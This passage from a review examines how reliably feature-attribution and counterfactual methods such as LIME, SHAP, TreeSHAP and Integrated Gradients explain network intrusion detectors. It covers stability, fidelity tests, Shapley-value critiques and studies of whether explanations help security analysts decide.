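Tolay also measured how much computation TreeSHAP needs to explain tree models, and how much its scores change when a flow changes slightly. The study used CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 connected devices. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed the duplicates and records with conflicting labels, which left 20.6 million records and ensured that no training record reappeared in the test data.

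To test stability, Tolay made small changes to nine features, such as the packet rate, in 50 attacks and 50 benign flows. The typical change was 1% of the feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept only changes that left the predicted class the same and moved the attack probability by at most 0.05. The overlap in the table is the number of features on both top-five lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

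| Measure | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, balanced test set | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Benign flows flagged | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to explain 5,000 flows | 5.6 s | 700.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Overlap of the top five features | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation of all features | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The forest raised the fewest false alarms and had the most stable explanations, but explaining it took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost. Its trees could be up to 20 levels deep, compared with eight for XGBoost, and TreeSHAP slows down sharply as trees get deeper. The forest's 0.14 seconds per explanation is no obstacle for a single alarm, but Tolay estimates that explaining the full test set of 3.1 million flows would take 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

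Unlike the overlap between repeated runs, these stability figures compare explanations before and after a change to the input. When Tolay repeated the analysis with the same changes to the flows, the results were identical. A small change can push a flow past a threshold and send it down another branch of a tree, in which case the explanation should change. XGBoost's lower overlap may therefore reflect how the model works rather than an error in TreeSHAP. Even so, an analyst can get different explanations for two almost identical flows. For all three models, the scores changed more for attacks than for benign flows.

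Tolay then tested ways to save time by explaining only some flows. On the balanced test set, explaining only the alarms saved about half the work but covered none of the missed attacks. A second policy added flows that the detector had classed as benign but given an attack probability above a low threshold. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.65% covered 95% of missed attacks and saved 23% of the work. On the full test set, where 95% of flows are attacks, this policy saved only 2.6%.

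Most networks have far fewer attacks than that. Tolay's figures imply that the policy explains about 53% of benign flows. If the same rates held on a network with 1% attacks, it would save about 46% of the work but still produce more explanations than anyone could read. An explanation for a missed attack helps only if someone has a reason to look at it. Tolay's measure of utility covers computing work and the share of attacks explained, and the study did not test whether analysts made better decisions.

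### A wrong answer can repeat

Defenders of feature attribution can fairly reply that the complaint about reruns applies only to methods that rely on sampling, not to TreeSHAP, IG or LRP. Their repeatability is a strong reason to prefer these three methods when an organization has access to the model and must reproduce an explanation months later for an audit.

But fixing LIME's random seed makes it repeat perfectly without reducing its error. If an unlucky random sample puts the wrong feature first, every run with that seed will put it first too. Without a fixed seed, an analyst could run LIME ten times and see from the spread of results which features it can't reliably rank.

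Explanations from deterministic methods can also vary with other choices, such as the background data or baseline. Plain gradients and IG both repeat exactly, yet Krishna and colleagues found that they disagree strongly with each other. Getting the same explanation twice is therefore no evidence that it describes the detector correctly.

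## Whether anyone can tell that an explanation is true to the model

Anyone can check an explanation of the two-sign detector against the four scores in the table. A neural network with thousands of weights has no comparable reference. Researchers can score extracted rules by how often they give the same label as the network, but a list of feature scores makes no predictions to compare. Researchers therefore measure fidelity indirectly, and all of their measures can rate a bad explanation highly or a good one poorly.

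### How well the surrogate fits

LIME's surrogate makes predictions near one input, so its local R-squared is the easiest measure to obtain. But a high value can hide a mistake about a particular feature. Suppose a detector's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.7 if a flow has unanswered SYN packets, and rises by another 0.1 if the flow has exactly one of two minor signs. If all eight combinations of these three features count equally, a linear surrogate reaches an R-squared of 0.98. It gives both minor signs a weight of zero, so LIME would leave them out of its explanation, although adding or removing either one always changes the score by 0.1. If the alarm threshold is 0.85, the minor signs decide whether a flow with unanswered SYN packets raises an alarm.

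R-squared can also stay the same while an explanation changes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this on US census data rather than security data, using a random forest that predicted from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each person's exact age in its input with the midpoint of an age range. The six conditions used three, five or ten ranges, either equally wide or holding roughly equal numbers of people.

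The median R-squared over 120 people was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 in the six other conditions. But when age was grouped into three equally wide ranges, LIME's score for age changed about three times as much as it did between two runs on exact ages. LIME's scores changed by more than their random variation in two of the six conditions, and KernelSHAP's did in all six.

This does not show that any of the explanations was wrong. Rounding the ages changed the forest's input, as Patel points out, so the explanations could be expected to change, and each could fit its own version of the problem equally well. But a steady R-squared is not evidence that an explanation has stayed the same. R-squared can also rise because the surrogate has an easier task. When Patel let LIME sort the numeric features into bins, as it does by default, the median R-squared rose to about 0.62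 because the surrogate had to fit only coarse groups of values.

The study covers one dataset, one feature and one model, so surrogates for a security classifier could have a very different R-squared. Still, at 0.545, the typical surrogate missed almost half of the variation in the forest's scores, and an analyst could not tell that from the bars alone.

### Removing the important features

Removal tests, such as descriptive accuracy, delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's score changes. They work for any explainer, but they can fail when features are redundant. If a detector raises an alarm for either of two signs and a flow has both, removing one sign changes nothing, so a test that removes features one at a time would count both as useless.

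An audit from 2026 shows how hard the results can be to read. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used food security data from Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features, to predict the level of malnutrition. They replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

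where $f(x)$ is the original prediction, $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the prediction after the replacement, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

| Model and explainer | 3 features removed | 10 | 41 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

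For XGBoost, Ralinirina and colleagues got the same result whether they removed three features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, with outputs so close to 0 or 1 that the measure no longer separated good explanations from bad ones.

The same numbers could also mean that the explanations were excellent. Removing the top three features changed the predictions by 38% on average, and removing another 79 added nothing, as would happen if XGBoost relied on only those three. The audit does not include a comparison with three features removed at random, which would help decide between the two readings. The ranking would be worthless if the predictions again changed by 38%, but good if they barely changed.

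The fidelity formula gives 1 when removing features does not change a prediction at all, but Ralinirina and colleagues describe a value near 1 as a sign that the removed features mattered. By the formula, removing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's predictions by only 1.6%, while removing SHAP's changed them by 16%, so SHAP had found more important features. The audit's overall "Trust Score", the average of fidelity and robustness to small changes in the input, still puts LIME ahead by 0.812 to 0.729, mostly because of LIME's higher fidelity score.

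The robustness part also has a weakness. For some very confident XGBoost predictions, TreeSHAP gave every feature a score of zero, which made the robustness formula divide by zero. The audit avoided this by adding a tiny constant to every score, but that turns an empty explanation into one where all features count equally, so two empty explanations match perfectly. This may have raised SHAP's robustness score on XGBoost, which was the highest in the audit at 0.978.

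Given the data, the figures are weak evidence about intrusion detectors. But a security team could make any of these mistakes with a fidelity score, so it should at least check whether a higher or lower score is better and what score a random ranking would get.

### Retraining without the features

Replacing a feature with zero or an average can create an input unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the model without the top features, as Arreche and Abdallah did, avoids this problem. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite a well-known version of this method called ROAR.

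If accuracy collapses after retraining, the deleted features held information that the new model could not find elsewhere, so the accurate original must have used at least some of them. But the original may have depended on them even if accuracy holds up, as Tolay's XGBoost detector did on the feature "Number". A retraining test would have marked a correct explanation of that detector as wrong.

A related test keeps the top features and deletes the rest. An explainer could pass it without describing the model, for example by always selecting duration for flows that the model flags and port for those it accepts. A new model could then predict the verdict from which feature was present, regardless of its value. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work on explanations that score well on removal tests by encoding the answer this way.

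### Planting the answer

A researcher can also write a detector by hand, as in the two-sign example, and check whether the explainer recovers its known logic. The answer is certain, but only for that detector. An explainer that passes may still fail on a trained network with many more features and interactions.

Planting a pattern in the training data is more realistic but less certain. Suppose a researcher makes every attack flow last exactly seven seconds. The network may learn this shortcut, or it may use packet counts that work equally well. If it uses packet counts and the explainer ranks them first, the explainer could be correct about the network and still fail the test. The researcher therefore has to confirm first that the network uses the shortcut, for example by changing the durations and checking whether its scores change.

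In one of two tests of this general kind, El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered traffic flows to fool a neural network, then checked whether explainers ranked the altered features highly. SHAP never ranked an altered feature first. On average it ranked them 123rd, compared with 73rd for LIME and 41st for PA-LIME, their version of LIME that respects protocol rules. But the neural network may not have relied on every altered feature, so a low rank is not necessarily a mistake by the explainer.

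In the other test, they listed six to eight features for each type of attack and counted how many appeared among an explanation's top 15. On average, PA-LIME's top 15 included only about 6% of the listed features. This test measures plausibility rather than fidelity, so an explanation would score badly if it faithfully described a detector that had learned a quirk of the laboratory data.

### Flows that cannot exist

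LIME and SHAP may ask about a UDP flow with a SYN flag, which cannot exist. The detector never saw such a flow in training, so its score there is largely an accident. The following two detectors give the same score to every flow that can exist:

| Flow | Can it exist? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP with SYN flag | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TCP without SYN flag | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| UDP without SYN flag | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
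| UDP with SYN flag | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose an analyst explains the first flow using the UDP flow without a flag as the reference. For detector A, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the SYN flag and −0.1 for the protocol. For detector B, they are zero for the flag and 0.3 for the protocol. Both calculations are correct, but an analyst would conclude that A reacts to SYN flags and B to TCP, even though the two detectors would give the same output on any real traffic.

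The theorem of El-Mahmoud and colleagues rules this out if the explainer queries only valid inputs. In the proof, the explainer runs on both models with the same input and the same random draws, so its first query is the same. Both models return the same output, so the next query is also the same, and so on to the end.

In the example, their repair would remove the SYN flag from the impossible UDP flow, which would then score 0.3. The explanation for both detectors would assign 0.2 to the protocol and 0.1 to the flag. A different repair could keep the flag and change the protocol back to TCP, giving a score of 0.6. The explanation for both detectors would then assign 0.05 to the protocol and 0.25 to the flag. The theorem guarantees that the two detectors get the same explanation under either repair, but not that either explanation is right.

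The condition is stricter for Integrated Gradients because the method uses gradients as well as scores. Two detectors can agree on every real flow and still get different gradient-based explanations. Suppose they are identical except that one ignores the TCP flag count of UDP flows and the other adds it to the score. The count is always zero for real UDP flows, so both detectors give those flows the same scores, but the gradient for the count is 0 in the first detector and 1 in the second.

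An input counts as "valid" if it obeys the listed rules, even if it is unlike any recorded traffic or impossible to produce with real packets. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested for neither problem. They show that if two models agree on valid inputs, the chance that their explanations differ is no greater than the chance that a run includes an invalid query, but they did not measure how often runs of standard LIME or SHAP include one.

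### The protocol-aware audit

The same study compared standard and protocol-aware explainers on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using neural networks, random forests and XGBoost. The protocol-aware version of KernelSHAP repairs altered flows before querying the model, as PA-LIME does. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT replace the all-zero baseline with a training flow near the decision threshold, but this does not guarantee that every query is valid.

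The table shows the LIME results for the neural networks. Overlap is the share of top features that repeated runs have in common. Faithfulness is the correlation between the size of a feature's LIME score and how much replacing the feature's value with its average lowers the model's score.

| Dataset | Overlap, standard | Overlap, protocol-aware | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, protocol-aware |
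|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable for all three kinds of model on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, while the protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575 across those six settings. On the other two datasets, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable than standard LIME for every model, so following the protocol rules does not always make LIME less stable.

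The perfect scores may have arisen trivially, because none of the altered flows changed the model's output. Every feature would then get a weight of zero, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would return the same list each time. Knowing how much the model's output varied could settle the question, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report it.

Faithfulness changed sign in five of the 12 LIME comparisons (the four in the table and XGBoost on CSE-CIC-IDS2018). In four of them it went from positive to negative, which seems to count against protocol-aware LIME. But the test may query impossible flows, because it replaces features with their averages. For example, a UDP flow could receive the average number of TCP flags. An explainer could therefore describe a model's behaviour on valid traffic correctly and still do badly on the test. The paper proves that the theorem's guarantee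 extends to a fidelity measure only if the measure's queries are also valid, but it does not count how often its own measure used invalid ones.

The choice of queries also changed which explainer ranked second. SHAP had the highest average score across the four neural networks with both the standard and the protocol-aware versions, at 0.63 and 0.62. Integrated Gradients came second with the standard versions, and DeepLIFT came second with the protocol-aware ones. A security team using this score to choose an explainer other than SHAP could therefore get a different answer depending on how each explainer treats impossible traffic.

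LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network. On NSL-KDD, their feature rankings had a correlation of −0.137, so features that LIME ranked higher had a slight tendency to rank lower in SHAP. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed much more closely, with a correlation above 0.91 on the same dataset. However, both methods used the same network and chose baselines the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

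Another test compared explanations before and after an attack on the network. Explanations from the protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients changed least. It is unclear whether this is good, because a faithful explanation may need to change when the classification does, and at a medium attack strength the network misclassified 51.5% of the flows it had previously classified correctly.

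The study is a preprint that does not report its data splits, random seeds or exact rule lists, so nobody can repeat it exactly. Readers also cannot separate the effect of PA-LIME's sampling from the effect of its repairs. The theorem does not depend on these details and is the more reliable part of the work.

### When the vendor controls the model

All of these measures assume that the model wasn't designed to produce misleading explanations. But a dishonest vendor can build a model that looks harmless under LIME and SHAP, so a customer who can only query a detector can't treat a harmless-looking explanation as proof that the detector is sound. A suspicious explanation is more useful because the customer can test it directly. If LIME suggests that a detector depends on the source port, the customer can resend the same traffic from other ports and see whether the alarms change.

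For stronger assurance, the customer would need evidence that the vendor can't easily stage, such as an independent audit with access to the weights and training data, or a trial on the customer's own traffic. The auditor should also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Outside audits of explanations may need very many queries, according to work that El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite, so a contract that limits queries could make a proper audit impossible.

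### A decisive feature can score zero

Shapley values can mislead even with a model that isn't designed to deceive and no sampling error. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began making this argument in 2023, in papers such as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which reports cases where irrelevant features scored higher than relevant ones.

They define relevance through sets of features that guarantee the model's output. A set is sufficient if holding its features at their current values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Otherwise it is irrelevant, because it is never needed to keep the output or to change it.

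Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two features. Rescaled to the range of a detector's scores, it looks like this:

| Signs present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Sign 2 only | 0.9 |
| Sign 1 only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 |

A flow has both signs and scores 0.7. Sign 1 alone guarantees this score, and without sign 1 the score is always something else. Sign 2 is therefore irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.6 when neither feature is known, 0.7 when only sign 1 is known to be present, and 0.8 when only sign 2 is. The Shapley values are

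$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.7-0.6)+(0.7-0.8)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.6)+(0.7-0.7)\bigr]=0.1$$

The decisive sign gets zero because its two contributions cancel out, and the irrelevant sign gets all the credit.

Létoffé and colleagues answer the objection that someone has to design such a model on purpose by arguing that there are arbitrarily many. They prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no classifier has an irrelevant feature with the largest score in absolute size. They also construct models with smooth outputs that have the same fault as the two-sign example. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that, in a single classifier, a decisive feature can have a score of zero while a useless one has the largest score. These results prove that such models exist, but they don't show how often a detector trained on real traffic behaves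 this way.

The examples assume that features are independent and all values are equally likely, which is unrealistic for network traffic. However, the problem does not depend entirely on the equal frequencies. If each sign occurs independently in 10% of background flows, the decisive sign 1 scores 0.14 instead of exactly zero, but the irrelevant sign 2 scores 0.32, more than twice as much.

The definition of relevance can also be challenged. Sign 2 is irrelevant to the exact score of 0.7, but an analyst usually cares about whether there is an alarm. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, sign 2 is also sufficient on its own, because every flow that has it scores 0.7 or 0.9, so both signs are relevant. This objection doesn't apply to the yes-or-no classifiers of Létoffé and colleagues, which output a verdict directly.

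Perhaps the best defence of SHAP is that it measures something other than a feature's influence on a single prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) disputes the common claim that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of zero. In Shapley's theory, that guarantee covers only features that never change the payout, whichever other features are known. It doesn't cover sign 2, which raises the model's score from 0.1 to 0.9 when sign 1 is absent. The theory therefore holds, but it is a mistake to read a zero as "this feature did not matter".

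Shapley values can answer the critics' question if the payout is changed to the probability that the score stays at 0.7 when only some features are known. With equal frequencies, this probability is 0.5 when neither sign or only sign 2 is known, and 1 whenever sign 1 is known. Sign 1 then gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and sign 2 gets zero, as the critics would want. Létoffé and colleagues mention follow-up work on correcting SHAP scores.

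### The same score for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models such as neural networks, a large family of explainers can't reliably show whether raising a feature's value would raise the score, or whether the feature affects the score at all.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear, as the theorem uses the term, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model simply adds up one function per feature. The theorem therefore covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not LIME or plain gradients.

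Suppose two detectors use only one feature, the packet rate, and both score a certain flow at 0.6. Each averages 0.3 over the background traffic, so by completeness the packet rate gets a SHAP score of 0.3 in both cases. Near this flow, the first detector's score rises with the packet rate, while the second's falls. A developer who reads the positive SHAP score as "more packets, more suspicion" would be right only about the first detector.

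The general proof works in the same way. It fixes how the model behaves near the input and then changes the model elsewhere until the feature has any score one likes. Any local behaviour can therefore go with any score. For every test that relies only on the scores, this gives

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of correctly identifying each of two possible behaviours. For instance, if a test always recognizes a rising score, there is a falling score that it never recognizes. Flipping a coin does just as well, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each.

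Several assumptions limit the theorem. The feature must have many possible values, and the baseline must include values outside the region of interest, which is usually true of packet rates but not of yes-or-no flags. The models must also be flexible enough to change slope away from the input. Most neural networks are, but linear models are not, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe linear models correctly. Random forests and XGBoost produce steps rather than slopes, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but a forest can behave like either detector in the packet-rate example.

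The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not prove that SHAP is wrong about any particular detector, and training may rarely produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average cases, and prove that for a simple family of curves with one feature, the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both of the developer's questions. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results are stronger evidence than the theorem is that the problem affects trained networks, although an intrusion detector could still be an exception.

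### Asking the detector directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. In their experiments, they made 20 copies of an input, varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded the model's outputs. They also used these outputs as the correct answers when judging the explainers, so their own approach was almost certain to do well. But its main advantage is that it measures the behaviour in question directly, instead of estimating it from a score that means something else.

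For a flow with 41 numeric features, making 20 copies per feature takes 820 queries, fewer than the 5,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used for one LIME explanation. An analyst who wants to know whether an alarm depended on a rare port can change the port to 443 and query the detector again. For the two-sign detector, this change lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and stops the alarm. The detector that needs only unanswered SYN packets scores 0.55 and still raises the alarm, so the test distinguishes two detectors that have identical Shapley values.

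The altered flows still have to be valid. Changing a TCP flow to UDP, for instance, also means removing its TCP flags, so the result shows the combined effect of both changes. Testing features jointly also takes many more queries. With 20 values for each feature, testing all 820 pairs would take 328,000 queries, so in practice someone has to choose which combinations to test. An explainer can be used to find candidates even if its scores are unreliable.

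## Whether explanations help analysts decide

An explanation can be the same on every run and describe the detector correctly, yet still leave an analyst unsure what to do. Few researchers have tested whether explanations help analysts decide. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58% of the security studies they reviewed aimed to help the people who use a model, but only 14% of the reviewed work included a user study, and those user studies had a median of eight participants.

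### What an alert requires of an analyst

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners and mapped the workflow of a security operations centre. Software collects low-level alerts from network sensors, host sensors and vulnerability scanners, then correlates and prioritizes them. Analysts triage the resulting alarms, confirm the real ones and stop the attack. Forensics and reverse engineering come afterwards. Each step needs different information:

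| Step | What the analyst has to find out | What feature scores contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or dismiss | Whether something harmful happened | Which values to look at first |
| Find the cause | Which machine, program or person was responsible, and what happened before | Little, because a flow record covers only one connection and a few recent counts |
| Choose a response | What would stop the harm, and what else it would disrupt | Nothing directly |

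For the SYN flood in the first section, SHAP may correctly attribute the alarm to the SYN error rate and the 138 recent connections. But a popular web server that has crashed can produce much the same record, because ordinary visitors keep trying to connect and get no reply. If the two records match, the detector gives them the same score and a faithful explainer gives them the same explanation. The analyst has to find out whether the server is running and who is trying to reach it, because a crashed server needs a restart and a flood needs filtering.

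A faithful explanation can make a false alarm more convincing. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a detector that looks for unusual activity in records of what programs do on a computer. The detector flagged a harmless maintenance process, and the explainer correctly identified the process's unusual actions. An analyst might take those actions as proof of an attack, or might recognize the maintenance job and dismiss the alarm. Finding out which happens more often would require a study with people.

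### Studies of what experts think

Durojaye and Naiseh, in *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained an XGBoost detector that reached 99% accuracy and asked nine experts to evaluate it with LIME explanations. Three were academics, three were machine learning engineers with experience in data science competitions, two often answered questions on Stack Overflow, and one was a security engineer. Durojaye and Naiseh do not report whether any of the nine handled alerts for a living.

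Six of the nine experts said they trusted the model based on the explanations, while the other three wanted more detail. Five said they might use it to make decisions, three were unsure and one would not. Durojaye and Naiseh had planned to evaluate how the explanations affected efficiency and the ability to spot the tool's errors, but they report only opinions. No expert had to judge an alert. Nobody rated the model without LIME either, so the six might have trusted a model with 99% accuracy even without explanations.

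Features are also easy to misread. The paper expands the connection flag "SF" as "Syn Flag", but in data with these features SF marks a connection that opened and closed normally. An analyst who made the same mistake could take a correct score for that flag as a sign of a SYN flood.

Bhusal and colleagues, who compared nine explainers, also interviewed four security experts. One, with over ten years of experience, looked at seven explanations of an alarm about system logs. About half of them gave a high rank to a log entry that the expert considered irrelevant. The expert wanted a measure of confidence in each ranking and found it hard to choose between the methods without one.

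A malware expert had no such trouble and would use only the explainers that ranked a certain property of the images in a PDF file first. This expert could therefore reject a faithful explanation of a detector that had learned something unexpected. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' usefulness for deciding what to do as low for logs and images, and low to medium for malware. These ratings are suggestive at best, because each task had only one or two experts.

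### Studies that measured decisions

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested whether the style of an explanation affects decisions. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. An AI recommendation came with every alert, and each person saw four alerts in each style:

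| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual ("if X were different, the alert would be less urgent") | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

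The last two styles did not differ statistically significantly from each other, but both did significantly better than either the confidence bar or the written reasons alone. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which would add 75 minutes for every 1,000 alerts. Rajhans also found that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

The study offers useful evidence that presentation matters, but little about LIME or SHAP, which it did not include. The recommendations came from a fixed template based on a GPT language model, not from a trained intrusion detector. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, cautions that 24 participants are too few for broad conclusions. Each percentage for correct decisions is based on 96 judgements, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 17 judgements.

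The study also had no condition without an explanation, and the paper does not report how often the AI's recommendation was right. If it was right 90% of the time, people would have done better by always following it than they did with any of the four explanations. The study's "trust calibration" score doesn't resolve this, because it is a single average from a questionnaire about trust. It can't show whether trust was high when the system was right and low when it was wrong, as well-calibrated trust would be.

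Evidence from real work is less encouraging. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added explanation tools to the software analysts used daily and recorded what the analysts did. The analysts did not use the tools much, and their decisions did not become more accurate. This suggests that adding an explainer to a dashboard is not enough to improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations help people who read them carefully, since few of the analysts seem to have done so.

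Analysts may make little use of explanations partly because the tools take time to learn. Nadeem and colleagues cite a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the most anomalous inputs, and even that could take analysts a full day to get used to. Explanations may also fail to address analysts' main complaint, since LIME can explain a false alarm but doesn't prevent later ones. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier studies of practitioners attributed the low adoption of machine learning to unreliable alarms and to models that security teams could not test adequately.

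### Whether people catch the classifier's errors

The most useful thing an explanation could do for an analyst is to reveal when the classifier is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide whether it does. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are real:

| Analyst | Real attacks confirmed | False alarms caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alarm | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
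| Sceptical | 65 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 80 |
| Discerning | 78 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 93 |

The first two analysts are equally accurate, but the sceptical one has dismissed 15 real attacks. A persuasive explanation could make the discerning analyst behave like the first, and a questionnaire would record this as increased trust.

A proper test would give people both correct and incorrect verdicts, show explanations to only some of them, and report the results for each kind of verdict separately. The errors should include both missed attacks and false alarms. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published for intrusion detectors or malware classifiers. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) similarly reports that few experiments have examined how confidence signals and similar cues affect analysts' decisions to escalate. The claim that LIME or SHAP helps analysts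 catch errors is therefore untested in security, although SHAP did help developers find a flawed model in the CTU-13 example.

### The smallest change that would clear an alert

Subasi and colleagues see no practical value in feature scores and recommend counterfactuals as one alternative. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the model classifies differently. For the two-sign detector, the counterfactual could be the same flow sent to a common port.

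With dozens of features, finding a good counterfactual takes a search. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, use a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators:

1. Train the model on flow records by adding random noise in small steps until nothing of the original remains, and have it learn to reverse the steps. Numbers such as duration get bell-curve noise, while categories such as protocol change at random.
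2. Take a flow that the detector flagged and add noise to it.
3. Remove the noise step by step, and at each step push the flow towards a benign verdict without letting it drift too far from the original.
4. Repeat with different noise to get several counterfactuals for the same flow.

The push in step 3 uses a classifier's gradient:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\nabla_x\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),\text{benign}\bigr)+\lVert x-x_0\rVert_1\Bigr]$$

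Here $x$ is the partly cleaned flow, $x_0$ is the original, $f$ is the classifier and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The term $\ell$ is large when the classifier still classifies the flow as an attack. The last term sums the changes to all features, so it penalizes flows far from the original.

The first version needed 2,500 steps. Galwaduge and Samarabandu then trained a faster model to do the work of two steps in one, and repeated this until 250 steps were enough. The table shows its results for 1,000 attack flows from each dataset. A counterfactual is successful if the detector classifies it as benign.

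| Dataset | Attacks with at least one success | Successes per ten attempts | Features changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 100% | 5.0 | 17.9 of 34 | 0.92 s |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 99% | 3.9 | 16.3 of 32 | 1.65 s |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 100% | 7.7 | 30.7 of 49 | 0.54 s |

The method is fast and nearly always finds a benign version, but it changes at least half of the features to do so. Knowing that an alert would clear if 18 values were different tells an analyst little about why it went off. An older method, DiCE, changed only 3.6 features on CIC-IDS-2017 and also succeeded for every attack, but it took 36 seconds. On CIC-DDoS-2019, DiCE succeeded for only 4% of attacks.

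### Whether the changes are feasible

The paper prints five counterfactuals for one attack from CIC-DDoS-2019, a UDP flow of two packets with about 581 bytes each. The detector still classed two of the five as attacks. The other three each combine a SYN flag, which only TCP has, with a protocol number other than TCP's. One of these three also has six PSH flags in a single packet, which has room for only one. Another has 77,926 bytes in a single packet, although an ordinary IP packet can hold at most 65,535, and a maximum packet length of zero.

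So none of the three benign versions is a valid input. Galwaduge and Samarabandu's method scored well on plausibility, but they measured it by how isolated each counterfactual was from its neighbours in the data, which doesn't check protocol rules. The objection that LIME and SHAP query impossible traffic is stronger here, because the impossible flow is the explanation itself. Filtering the counterfactuals through protocol rules, as PA-LIME does with its queries, might help, but could leave few to show.

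Even a valid counterfactual may not tell a defender what to do. Much of the research on counterfactuals concerns loan applications, where an applicant who learns that they would have been approved with less debt can pay some off. In an intrusion, the attacker controls most of the features, and a change that makes the detector accept a network flow doesn't make the flow harmless. Counterfactuals can still show a defender where the detector's boundary between benign and malicious traffic lies.

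### From counterfactuals to filtering rules

Galwaduge and Samarabandu propose turning counterfactuals into filtering rules that defenders can use. They collect the flows from one type of attack and the counterfactuals generated for them, then train a decision tree to tell the two apart. The paths that lead to groups with more than 90% benign flows become rules for what to let through.

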